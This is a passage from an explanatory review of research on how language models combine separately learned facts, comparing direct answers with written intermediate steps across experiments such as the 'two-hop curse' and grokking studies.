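Steps also reduced the amount of training data needed. Models trained on local data needed about 200 million tokens before their free chains reached their best accuracy. Prystawski and colleagues compared them with a model that saw all the variables together, including the held-out pairs. That model needed about 650 million tokens to answer equally well without steps. With more training, its direct answers could become more accurate than the chained ones, so the advantage of steps was faster learning.

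The pattern was much the same in models with 4 million to 87 million parameters. A model with fewer than 9,000 parameters could not learn the probabilities at all.

### Functions that never shared a document

*A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) reached a related result using a different approach. It studied models that must infer a task from examples in the prompt. For example, if a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with another country, the model should supply that country's capital.

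Their theory treats text as the product of reusable operations, such as "name the capital of", and assumes an ideal predictor that has learned the exact distribution of such text. As the prompt gains examples, the predictor makes a limited number of mistakes before it settles on the right operation, and the limit grows with the number of building blocks in the operation's description. If the predictor must answer directly, the limit depends on the description of two operations combined. If the examples include the intermediate result, the limit for each step depends on the description of only one operation, averaged over all possibilities for the other. In the theory, writing the intermediate result after the answer brings no such improvement, because the predictor has already had to apply both operations.

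Hahn and Goyal tested this with an artificial world of 30 objects and 10 functions, each of which turns one object into another. They made sure that two of the functions never occurred in the same generated document, then gave models up to 14 examples of the two applied in sequence:

| What the model had to write | Result when the two functions had never shared a document |
|---|---|
| Only the answer | Even the largest model, with 85 million parameters, failed |
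| The answer, then the intermediate object | Only the larger models could do it, and less well than with the intermediate object first |
| The intermediate object, then the answer | Even the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, could do it |

The second format probably helped larger models because its examples showed the intermediate objects of earlier cases, which makes the two functions easier to identify. Putting the intermediate object first also lets the model use it for the current case.

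The models had much less trouble with the two functions in another group of tasks, where they had to find an object that stood in certain relations to objects in the prompt. Accuracy dropped significantly only on some of the most complicated of these tasks. The models could therefore use knowledge from separate documents in one context. They had difficulty when getting from one function to the other required an intermediate object that was not written down.

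Hahn and Goyal also ran a small check on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a commercial model of the time, using operations such as reversing a string of ten letters. There are more than 100 trillion such strings, so the model had almost certainly not seen the test strings before. An intermediate result again helped more when it came before the answer than when it came after.

### What later work confirmed and qualified

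Both studies used very small models and came before models trained to reason at length, but their central finding about direct answering has held up in larger artificial worlds. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a test with 100,000 invented individuals. The standard models correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about held-out individuals. When asked for the birthday of such a person's friend, they almost always failed, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

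Models fail less completely on questions about the real world. In *Omanic* (2026), the compositionality gap was about 40%, although some of the facts behind the models' correct answers may have appeared together in training documents.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can also learn to answer multi-hop questions without written steps, but only from a great deal of training data. Prystawski and colleagues' comparison model likewise needed 650 million tokens. A low score without written steps therefore reflects the amount and kind of training as well as what the architecture can do.

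The finding that models choose good steps for themselves needs more qualification. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, were inspired by the Bayesian networks but used messier training texts. Their variables were letters with whole-number values, connected by rules such as "B is A plus 1". Each training text contained a short fragment of a longer chain, mixed with unrelated letters that had random values, while the test required the whole chain.

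Without an example in the prompt, the models almost never wrote the letters in the right order. But when Yin and Wang supplied the correct chain up to some point, the models almost always gave the correct next value. They had learned the links between letters but not the order in which to use them. One worked example with different numbers was enough to show them the order. In one setting, with five-letter chains and training fragments of up to three letters, the models wrote complete, correct chains in 99.6% of cases when given the best prompts.

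The unrelated letters probably explain much of the difference from the earlier result. In Prystawski and colleagues' local data, whatever appeared next to a variable was usually relevant to it, so a model that continued the text tended to write something useful. Yin and Wang also found that performance was weak when the fragments covered less than about 30% of the full chain and rose sharply above that point, so a chain of ten letters needed fragments of about three letters. They warn that their conclusions may not carry over directly to models trained on natural language.

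Good steps also need locality within the written chain, meaning that the relevant information has to be nearby in the text. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue that a model can learn to reason step by step if the next token depends only on a short stretch of recent text, because it can then learn each short transition separately and combine transitions into chains it has never seen. In artificial data of this kind, small transformers learned to reproduce over 95% of all possible chains after training on as little as one in 100 billion of them.

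They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve equations in three ways:

| What the model wrote | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the answer | 56.4% |
| Each operation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides" | 58.7% |
| Each operation, followed by the resulting equation | 97.3% |

The operations were relevant to the problem but hardly helped on their own, because the model had to reconstruct the current equation from everything before it to choose the next operation. Writing out the equation removed that need.

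A second task was a stricter version of the irrelevant-step control. The model read a story in which people moved objects, then said where one person would look for an object. It scored 86.6% when it retold the story and recorded after each event where everything was and what each person believed. It scored 43.8% when it retold the story and described only the change that each event made. Those answers were also hundreds of tokens long, so the length of a chain cannot account for the benefit.

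Large models also seem to rely on nearby text when they reason. Nadgir and colleagues limited two Qwen3 models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, to attending only to the question and their most recent tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller model kept three quarters of its accuracy with 70 recent tokens, even though its correct solutions averaged nearly 1,000 tokens. With 70 tokens picked at random from its earlier reasoning, it solved none of the problems. On graduate-level science questions, it needed about 900 recent tokens to keep three quarters of its accuracy.

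### From toy networks to text from the web

Researchers can count which things appear together in real training text if the developer has published it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) does this for OLMo, a family of open models. It examines single facts, such as a country's currency, and measures how well a simple linear rule captures how the model gets from the country to the answer. The quality of this rule correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names appeared together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for how often the first name appeared at all and 0.59 for the second. Appearing together therefore matters in real text too, although the study concerns how models represent single facts and does not test chains.

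Collections of worked solutions provide similar evidence. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) uses the reasoning-gap theorem to explain why a model can judge single steps more reliably than whole solutions. Individual steps had a similarity of 0.935 to the training data, compared with 0.760 for whole solutions, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. A new problem may therefore consist of familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, which is when chaining should help.

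But large models may benefit from written steps without working through the inference in order. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) compares giving a model a whole written chain with giving it only short pieces of one. In one configuration on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy was 49.8% without a chain, 75.9% with pieces of length three and 79.7% with the full chain, so the short pieces produced nearly 90% of the gain. The paper attributes this to associations between words that occur close together, which the model can use without following the whole argument. This resembles Liu and colleagues' suggestion that a written "Hay" may work as a strong cue. The result is weaker evidence against step-by-step inference if the pieces also give away the chain's conclusion.

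The toy experiments explain why steps are useful better than they explain why a chatbot writes useful ones. Every text in Prystawski and colleagues' data named a target variable, then listed other variables before giving the target's value, so a model that wrote intermediate variables was only continuing the format it had learned. Few web pages state a question and then list the facts that connect it to the answer, though textbook solutions come close. Today's reasoning models learn much of this behaviour in later training.

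Web text also mixes the three kinds of data that the experiment kept apart. An encyclopaedia article groups related things, like the local data. An alphabetical directory places unrelated names side by side, like the wrongly local data. A very long document may mention so much that few of its connections stand out. Two facts that seem far apart may share a page the evaluator has never seen, which would let the model learn the connection directly.

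If the account holds for large models, models that answer directly should score higher on composite questions whose component facts often appear in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues found this effect when they put two invented facts in the same fine-tuning document. Step-by-step scores should depend less on whether the facts appear together, as long as the model has learned each one. An evaluator can test this prediction on a model like OLMo by counting the training documents that contain both facts, but not on most commercial models, because their training text is secret.

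## Experiments that teach a model two facts separately

Researchers who train a model on invented facts do not need to see the model's secret training text, because they control which facts appear together in training and which appear separately.

### Invented couples

Balesni and colleagues, who invented Russ, Hay and Showing, ran four such experiments. For the first, they made up 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. They used the triplets in two ways:

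| | 450 triplets | 243 triplets |
|---|---|---|
| The two atomic facts | Training | Training |
| Composite question, answered step by step | Training | Test |
| Composite question, answered directly | Training | Test |

The composite questions about the 243 triplets are the held-out combinations. The researchers phrased each question and answer in 30 ways, so that the model would learn the fact and not just one wording of it. This gave (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

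The researchers trained four models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They then asked each model the held-out composite questions, once with step-by-step answers and once with direct answers, showing it 20 solved examples each time. All four models had learned the atomic facts and scored high when answering step by step, although GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When answering directly, all four scored at chance level, even though the researchers restricted Llama's and Qwen's output to possible answers.

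A model that has partly learned the answer can still score at chance level, because it gets no credit for ranking the correct city second. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers therefore also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer more probability. The loss on the correct answers was almost the same as the loss on answers shuffled at random between questions, so the models gave the correct city about as much probability as a city from another question.

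### Where the high step-by-step score came from

The models had practised writing steps, because the training data contained step-by-step answers for the other 450 triplets. Their high scores therefore reflect chain-of-thought training as well as chain-of-thought prompting. To separate the two, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on two reduced sets of data:

| Training data | Atomic facts | Step-by-step score | Direct score |
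|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts and composite questions answered both ways | High | High | Chance |
| Atomic facts and composite questions answered directly | About as high | Much lower | Chance |
| Atomic facts only | About as high | Much lower | Chance |

Without the worked examples, prompting the model to reason step by step produced far fewer correct answers, although it recalled the atomic facts about as well as before. One plausible reason is that training on thousands of short answers made Llama less likely to write out its reasoning, but the experiment does not test this. A low step-by-step score after such training is therefore poor evidence that a model has not learned the facts.

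### Two failed repairs

In the second experiment, Balesni and colleagues tested the layer-timing explanation by training only layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the spouse facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplace facts. They then trained all the layers on composite questions, and went through the whole sequence twice. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model somewhat worse at single facts and step-by-step answers, which makes the result harder to interpret.

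The other repair was meant to help the model find the bridge entity. The researchers took the hidden state from layer 10 at the end of a phrase such as "Russ's spouse" and added a penalty if it did not indicate Hay. One version required the state to predict "Hay" as the next word, and the other required it to resemble the list of numbers that represents "Hay" when the word enters the network.

The penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on the held-out ones, so the model had not learned a general way to identify a spouse when answering a question. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that neither version required the model to use Hay for the second lookup. The experiment therefore shows that these two repairs failed, but not whether a better one exists.

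### Facts that share a document or a prompt

The third experiment changed only where the facts appeared. Each training document now contained both facts about a couple, with the marriage always first. Llama's direct accuracy on the held-out questions rose above chance.

The researchers then put other sentences between the two facts. Details about the couple, such as their heights and their love of climbing, made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered the accuracy, and facts about ten returned it to chance, though the loss remained better than chance. Putting the two facts in the same document helps less when a lot of similar material separates them, as it might in a long list or directory.

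Balesni and colleagues suggest that when both facts appear in one document, the model learns to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ", because it learns to predict each word from all the words before it. If so, the model can answer correctly without identifying Russ's spouse. Prystawski and colleagues' small models may have done something similar when they answered directly about distant variables that had appeared in the same text.

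The researchers also tested Llama without extra training by putting the facts in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples. This open-book test supplies both facts, so the model does not have to retrieve either from its parameters. Llama's direct answers were again better than chance. Even with the facts in the prompt, the best models in *Physics of Language Models* reached only about 50% accuracy on the birth-year question, compared with 33% for guessing, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

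### One invented fact and one familiar fact

The questions about favourite programming languages, which Llama could sometimes answer directly, come from the fourth experiment. Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts, each linking an invented person to something real. One fact, for example, was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language is Scala. They trained Llama only on these facts, with no composite questions.

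Llama could recall over 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones. It is unlikely to name the creator of Nadia's favourite language if it cannot recall who created Scala, so 65% is a rough ceiling for the direct score. The actual score of about 20% was just under a third of that. Results varied a great deal between subjects. In preliminary tests, differences in learning rate, length of training and number of wordings did not explain why this experiment succeeded when the one with invented couples failed.

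Later papers call the failure the "two-hop curse", a name that comes from an earlier version of the work. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) titled that version *The Two-Hop Curse* and claimed in the subtitle that models trained on A→B and B→C "fail to learn" A→C. The later version has a more cautious title and concludes that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the test with one familiar fact and got similar results from ordinary training, with 17% for Llama 3 and 11% for Qwen 2.5. Shi's explanation is that the second lookup needs the hidden state the model has when it reads about Scala, and ordinary training does not make the phrase "Nadia's favourite language" produce that state. This is close to the explanation based on a mismatch between output form and input form.

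Shi therefore added a penalty for the distance between the two states:

$$L_{read} = \frac{\lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}$$

Here h is the state of the model being trained at the end of "Nadia's favourite language", and e is the state of the original model when it reads "Scala" in the sentence "This is about Scala". Both come from layer t, which Shi chose as the point where the second lookup has finished using the bridge entity (layer 18 in Llama). A second penalty keeps the states for other people's favourite languages from changing.

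With these penalties and no composite questions in training, direct accuracy rose to 49% for Llama and 41% for Qwen. The models scored 67% and 66% when Shi named the bridge entity in the question, so the new method achieved most of the possible accuracy. The two penalties that Balesni and colleagues tried in their second experiment left Llama at 16% to 22%. Those penalties also acted on the bridge entity, but they pulled its state towards the output word or the input word rather than towards the state the model has after reading the name in context.

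Shi also tested changed facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a person the model already knew. After ordinary training, Qwen scored 30% on composite questions that used the new fact as their first step. Adding reasoning exercises about each changed fact did not help (27%), but Shi's method, which changes how the model stores the fact, raised the score to 71%. Qwen scored 54% on the same chains with its original facts.

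### A hundred thousand invented people

All these experiments taught new facts to already trained models. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* instead trained small models from scratch, mainly a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It used 100,000 invented people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. The researchers split the people into two groups of 50,000, and everyone's friend and enemy came from their own group.

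The models read biographies of all 100,000 people. For the first group only, the researchers added further text, in nine different versions. They then trained the models to answer questions about three quarters of the first group, and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the second group. The table gives the accuracy on two-hop questions for five of the nine versions:

| Added text about the first group | Example | First group | Second group |
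|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts in database style | Marcus Halloway, birthday: June 14, 1967 | 1% | 1% |
| Combined facts that name the friend | Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford. | 2% | 2% |
| Combined facts that leave the friend unnamed | Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. | 54% | 1% |
| The same in database style | Marcus Halloway, friend's birth city: Ashford | 71% | 1% |
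| Combined facts in both styles, with and without the friend's name | All of the above except the single facts | 76% | 1% |

No version of the added text raised the success rate for the second group above 2%, and a model with a Llama-type architecture showed the same pattern. In some versions the added text crowded out the biographies, and knowledge of single facts about the second group fell as low as 37%. But missing knowledge cannot explain the failure, because the success rate was zero even on questions whose two parts the model had answered correctly.

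The 76% for the first group is harder to interpret, because the added text stated the combined facts. A model trained on "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can answer where his friend was born without having learned anything about Delia Crane. Two results suggest that the model often did this. It correctly named a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time, less often than it correctly answered questions about them. On questions for which it answered both parts correctly, its accuracy was also 60%, lower than its overall score, whereas a model that combines facts should do better on these questions. These results are not conclusive, because a network might represent a friend without being able to produce the full name. The researchers suspect that the model learned associations about particular people from the added text instead of a general skill.

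Sentences that named the friend did not help, although they put both facts side by side. By contrast, shared documents did help in Balesni and colleagues' third experiment. The reason may be that a model can predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane" alone, without connecting Ashford to Marcus, but the same is true of the shared documents about Russ and Hay. The two studies also differ in model size and training method, and it is unclear which difference matters.

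The researchers tested only direct answering, so their results cannot show how many of the second group's questions a model would have answered with written steps. The model had often learned who the friend was and when the friend was born, so it had the facts needed for a step-by-step answer. However, a small model trained only on biographies would probably need examples before it could write such an answer, as the results for Llama without worked examples suggest.

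### Practice as the second step

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on artificial facts like those Wang and colleagues had used, which let them control whether each fact appeared alone, as the first step of a combination or as the second.

In one experiment, the researchers chose some facts and removed every training question that used them as a second step. For example, the model could still learn that Hay was born in Showing and practise using that fact as a first step, as in a question about the mayor of the city where Hay was born. But it never saw a question like the one about Russ's spouse, in which Hay's birthplace comes second. The model failed on all questions that used the chosen facts as a second step, while its accuracy on other questions did not change. When facts had appeared more often as a second step,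 the model could also use them that way earlier in training.

The first step was less demanding than the second, as in the standard network of Zhang and colleagues. After long training, the model could answer questions whose first fact it had never seen in any combination. This worked when 80% of the other facts had appeared in combinations, but not when 50% or 30% had. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference between the steps to the way a transformer reads from left to right. When the model reaches the end of "Russ's spouse", it is in the same state whether or not a second relation follows, so training on the single fact also affects how it processes the first half of the composite question. Nothing similar helps with the second step. On three-hop questions, too, only the first fact could be one the model had never seen in a combination.

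Ye and colleagues trained a model only on composite questions, without training it on the atomic facts separately. The model still learned to answer new combinations of those facts, but it took longer.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, a study of how much information models can store, fits these results. It suggests that transformers must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but not to answer them step by step. A fact would then be stored once for use in the first step and again for use in the second. When the model writes out the steps, it can use the same stored copy for both.

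### How much practice longer chains need

For longer chains, the amount of practice needed grows quickly. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* measures this in small GPT-2-type models that learned about 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The models read every atomic fact and a random sample of composite questions with direct answers, and then had to answer questions outside the sample:

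| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions in a successful run | Accuracy | Accuracy with half as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | Not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions by ten. The share of all possible questions used in the successful runs fell from a half to an eighth, so the models were generalising and not just memorising. But they generalised only above a certain amount of data, and with half that amount they learned almost nothing.

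The number of possible combinations matters more than the length of the chain. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 training questions were enough for the model to learn four-hop questions. Training order also matters. Models that started with two-hop questions and moved on to longer ones needed only 40,000 three-hop questions or 100,000 four-hop questions. Mixing easy and hard questions from the start helped much less.

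The conditions were favourable because the people and relations in the test questions had all appeared in many training combinations. If real models learn similarly, a model with a good direct score on two-hop questions may well fail on four-hop questions, even if it has learned every fact involved.

### Is exposure to combinations necessary?

According to the study of 100,000 invented people, a model can answer two-hop questions about people directly only if its pretraining data included them in combinations. The example of Nadia and her favourite programming language shows that this claim is too broad, at least for the person with whom a question begins. No pretraining document mentioned Nadia, and later training presented her in only one fact, yet Llama correctly answered a fifth of the composite questions about people like her.

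It may still hold for the second fact. The following hypothesis would reconcile most of the results: an ordinary transformer can start from a fact it has never seen in a combination, but it can continue only with a fact that it has already practised using as a second step. None of these studies tested the hypothesis on a large pretrained model, but the results line up with it:

| Test | First fact seen in combinations? | Second fact practised as a second step? | Direct answering |
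|---|---|---|---|
| Invented couples | No | No | Chance |
| Second group of the 100,000 people | No | No | 1–2% |
| Artificial facts, second fact new to that position | Yes | No | Fails |
| Artificial facts, first fact new to combinations | No | Yes | Succeeds late in training |
| Invented person, familiar programming language | No | Probably, in pretraining | About 20% |

The "probably" in the last row is the weak point, because web text often refers to well-known things indirectly, for instance by mentioning the creator of the language a program is written in. Llama may have been trained on facts about Scala used in this way, but nobody has checked its training text.

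The study of the 100,000 people cannot show whether the hypothesis is right, because nobody in the second group had a friend in the first. A new version could give some people in the second group friends in the first. If the hypothesis is right, a model should be able to directly answer questions about these friends, provided its training made it combine facts and not just memorise combined statements. If the model still failed, the person at the start of the question would need exposure too.

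Another possible explanation is that Llama was trained on thousands of contexts mentioning Scala and only a few mentioning Hay, so it may represent Scala better, whether or not any of those contexts combined two facts. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper by Balesni and colleagues similarly suggested that a model may need to encounter an entity in varied contexts in training before it can use that entity as a bridge. Shi's results are compatible with both explanations. They show that the way a model stores the first fact accounts for much of the failure, but the model always knew the second fact from pretraining. The training data for the invented couples included only one combination for every two atomic facts, compared with about seven for every fact in the work of Ye and colleagues.

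The hypothesis applies only to standard transformers with standard training, because several changes remove the need for practice. The identity exercise of Lin and colleagues let small networks answer two-hop questions without having seen any. Zhang and colleagues started with a standard network that failed on second facts it had never practised, and trained its upper layers on those facts as hidden states instead of words. Accuracy on composite questions improved substantially, although the extra training included none. Their looped network did well without this training.

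Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used a harder test, in which the bridge entity never appeared in any two-hop training example. A standard transformer and an ordinary looped transformer both answered almost none of these questions. The looped network of Zhang and colleagues may have had an easier task, because their held-out facts involved entities that also appeared in other combinations.

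Zhang and Chen then built looped networks that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as an input word, much as writing "Hay" would, but without showing it to the reader. Two of the three versions answered nearly all the questions correctly when trained to predict only the answers. But language models learn to predict every word of a text, and with that training, accuracy rose and then fell. The second lookup stopped working, although the model could still recall both facts.

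## Training on worked steps and transfer to unseen combinations

Zhang and Chen's looped networks could combine facts because they passed the bridge entity on as an ordinary input word. An ordinary transformer can do much the same if it is trained to write the bridge entity down. Such training changes the model, so anyone comparing scores needs to know how much of a gain came from training and how much from the prompt.

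### Long training on final answers

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on their artificial facts and gave it only the final answers to the two-hop questions. After about 14,000 parameter updates, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on held-out combinations of familiar facts had not risen above 9.2%. That accuracy kept rising with further training and approached 100% after about 50 times as many updates as the network had needed to fit the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

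After 2 million updates, the network still had zero accuracy on questions that required combining the 5% of facts it had seen only individually in training.

Wang and colleagues examined the network at different points in training to find out why. At first it memorised the two-hop answers, linking "Russ, spouse, birthplace" directly to "Showing". Later it developed a second route, in which the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers use it to look up the second fact. Memorising everything requires storing 40,000 atomic facts and about 274,000 two-hop facts, while the second route needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, or 80,000 in all. The second route develops because the training method favours solutions that need less storage.

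The saving and the speed of learning both grow with the number of two-hop questions per atomic fact. With 18 questions per fact, the network reached 96.7% on held-out combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the number of questions per fact fixed made no such difference.

A fact must appear as a second step during training for the same reason. Otherwise, nothing in training leads the network to store a copy of it in the upper layers. Comparisons don't need this second copy, because a network can look up two people's ages at once in the same lower layers to say who is older. In that task, long training did lead to correct answers about people whose ages had never appeared in a comparison.

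Networks that reuse their layers can also pass the harder two-hop test. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, taught such a network 2,000 new facts after it had learned to combine the old ones. The network could often combine a new fact with an old one immediately if the new fact came first in the question. When the new fact came second, it found the bridge entity but needed another long period of training or many more examples to find the answer. Sharing layers may therefore reduce the need for practice less than Zhang and colleagues' results with a looped network suggested.

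He and colleagues also found a faster alternative to grokking. They added questions that paired each neglected fact with a familiar one, in both positions, and the network learned to combine the neglected facts within 300,000 updates instead of about a million. When they added only questions with the neglected fact in second place, accuracy still rose late in training, but the network no longer used the bridge entity and failed to combine new facts with old ones. A high score on one held-out test is therefore weak evidence of a general skill.

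### The same facts with the bridge entity written out

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kind of data and network, and also trained a second network to output the bridge entity before the answer. Both networks received the same input.

| Test questions | Trained on final answers | Trained on the bridge entity, then the answer |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations | Near 100%, but only after very long training | Near 100% within about 4,000 updates |
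| Combinations of facts that had appeared only on their own | No success after millions of updates | Large gains; 99.4% for a two-layer network after 20,000 updates |

Neither network was instructed to think step by step, so the difference must come from the training examples, not the prompt.

With chatbots this is easier to overlook, because the training and the prompt often change together. In the experiment with invented couples, for instance, the high step-by-step scores depended on worked examples in training as well as on the prompt. A researcher has to give the same model both forms of the question to measure the effect of the prompt, and keep the question fixed while varying the training data to measure the effect of training. Comparing a model trained and tested on direct answers with one trained and tested on written steps measures only the combined effect.

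Yao and colleagues' result on their harder test shows transfer to facts that the network had never used in a combination, but it is weak evidence of transfer to new pairs of relations, like the pair in the question about Lima and the Andes. They describe the test as one with new pairs, but according to their account of how they generated the data, they divided the facts, as Wang and colleagues did, and not the relations. With 200 relations, only 40,000 ordered pairs are possible, so the average pair appeared about seven times in the roughly 274,000 two-hop training questions.

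The best ratio of two-hop questions to atomic facts also changed. With final answers only, a higher ratio had meant faster learning. With written steps, Yao and colleagues tried ratios from 0.001 to 12.6 and found that smaller ones led to faster transfer, although very small ones made the pattern harder to learn. They suggest that the network takes longer to memorise a larger set of questions before it picks up the pattern. A network that writes "Hay" also needs no second copy of Hay's birthplace, so it may need only enough two-hop questions to learn the procedure.

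Inside the trained network, Yao and colleagues found a circuit with two stages:

1. The network looks up Russ's spouse and outputs "Hay". The name is readable from layer 3 for facts that had appeared in combinations and from layer 5 for the others.
2. The network takes "Hay" as input, combines it with "birthplace" and outputs "Showing". It no longer uses "Russ" or "spouse".

Each stage runs in a separate forward pass, so a network with only two layers can learn the task. This also means the circuit is not strictly latent composition. In a test closer to latent composition, the researchers replaced the bridge entity with a blank and ran the input through the trained layers twice. The network could still predict the answer, but the second run gave it the same advantage that a looped network has.

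After training on one-hop and two-hop questions, the network could not answer three-hop questions, although it could answer the two overlapping two-hop questions within each one. When the researchers added three-hop questions to the training data, accuracy on new three-hop questions rose above 90%.

### What the mathematical bound assumes

Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this transfer. They set an upper limit on the generalisation error, which is the difference between a model's average loss on test questions and on training questions. The limit depends on divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. For training with written steps, it takes the form

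$$\text{error}^2 \le \frac{2R^2\alpha}{N}\,\bigl(D_{steps} + D_{answer}\bigr).$$

N is the number of training examples, α is the share of test questions of the unfamiliar kind, and R reflects how widely the loss can vary. The first divergence compares training and test data on how the written steps follow from the question, as "Hay" follows from "Russ, spouse, birthplace". The second compares them on how the answer follows once the steps are written, as "Showing" follows from "Hay" and "birthplace". If the training data cover both kinds of transition well, both divergences are small, even if no training example leads from Russ to Showing.

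The proof assumes that the training examples are independent and that extreme losses are rare. It also assumes that familiar and unfamiliar test questions do not overlap, and that training lasts long enough to remove the divergence for familiar questions.

The bound gives only limited support for training on steps. A high upper limit does not mean that the error is high, so the bound cannot prove that training on answers alone must fail. The sum of the two divergences is also never smaller than the single divergence between question and answer that it replaces. The case for steps therefore depends on training bringing both divergences close to zero, and the evidence that it does comes from the experiments. If a test needs something that has zero probability in the training data, the divergence is infinite and the bound sets no limit. The bound also does not describe how errors build up over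 many steps.

### Errors in the worked steps

A version of the bound for training data with errors rises with the share of errors, but it does not distinguish between errors in different places. In the experiments, the place mattered a great deal. Yao and colleagues replaced some of the entities in the two-hop training examples with random ones and tested a two-layer network on combinations of facts that it had seen only on their own:

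| Share of examples with an error | Only the final answer wrong | Only the bridge entity wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.8% | 51.3% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 77.6% | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| 40% | 49.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A wrong bridge entity caused nearly all the harm, even when the final answer was right. An example that names the wrong spouse for Russ but still ends in "Showing" trains the model on two false steps, because the spouse is wrong and Showing is not that person's birthplace. A developer who checks only final answers would keep every such example.

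The researchers traced one of the network's mistakes on a two-hop question to a single bad training example that began with the same fact. The network still gave the right entity when prompted for that fact alone, but in the two-hop question it gave the wrong entity from the bad example. Errors in worked steps can therefore impair a model's use of a fact that it still gives correctly in isolation.

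Yao and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on school mathematics. Training on worked solutions raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score on GSM8K from 33% to 74%, while training on answers only lowered it to 23%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 rose from 15% to 79% with worked solutions and to 19% with answers only. The pretrained models were much less sensitive to noise in the solutions. In a shorter run, Qwen scored 69.4% after training on clean solutions and 68.8% at the highest noise setting, with calculations skipped or their results changed.

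If Qwen had been learning arithmetic from these solutions, the errors should have hurt more. It probably knew the arithmetic already and learned mainly to write out its work. Much of the gain would then be elicitation, and a better prompt might have produced some of it without training. In the artificial experiments, by contrast, the network had no earlier knowledge to elicit.

### How finely to divide the steps

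Worked solutions also differ in how much of the working they include. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, tested the effect of this on problems made up of many small calculations. In one, a network trained to find the length of the longest increasing series of numbers in lists of 4 and 16 numbers, and was then tested on lists of 10. In another, it counted the possible paths along a row of open and blocked positions, training on rows of 20 and 40 positions and being tested on rows of 30. A pretrained model also learned to recover equations from example values, in two versions that differed in what changed between training and test.

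| Task | Answers only: familiar cases → new cases | Full steps: familiar cases → new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Longest increasing series | 97% → 14% | 99.5% → 75% |
| Counting paths | 83% → 21% | 100% → 81% |
| Recovering equations, first version | 39% → 2% | 100% → 96% |
| Recovering equations, second version | 49% → 13% | 95% → 91% |

In the first two tasks, the scoring was stricter for written steps because the intermediate values also had to be right. Even with up to 10 million examples, the networks trained on answers alone reached only about 30% on new lengths, though they became nearly perfect on familiar ones.

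The researchers then deleted steps at random from the worked solutions. Networks transferred best when the solutions kept 70% or all of their steps, and worse when they kept 30% or 50%. The difference was already clear with 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, when complete solutions led to 55% to 75% accuracy on new lengths and less complete ones led to under 40%.

Repeating, within each step, the information that step depends on also helped. In the first equation task, removing this repetition cut accuracy from 95% to 13% on new cases and from 97% to 44% on training cases, so the repetition helped the model learn the task as well as apply it to new cases. This fits the result of Nadgir and colleagues, whose model solved equations well only if it wrote out the current equation after each operation.

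Wang, Huang and colleagues explain the transfer by overlap. The worked solution for a list of 16 numbers begins with a solution for its first 10, so a network trained on the longer list has practised the shorter one. The networks probably learned the individual transitions from one step to the next. They cannot have relied on having seen the same solutions before, because a row of 30 open or blocked positions has more than a billion possible forms, and even 10 million training examples would cover less than 1% of them. The test lengths lay between the training lengths, so the main results do not show whether the networks could write longer chains than they had practised.

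The drawback of finer steps is that the model has to write more for every answer. Wang, Huang and colleagues say that nobody has a good way to measure how fine the steps are in ordinary prose, and that they did not test very large models.

### Steps learned for one skill at a time

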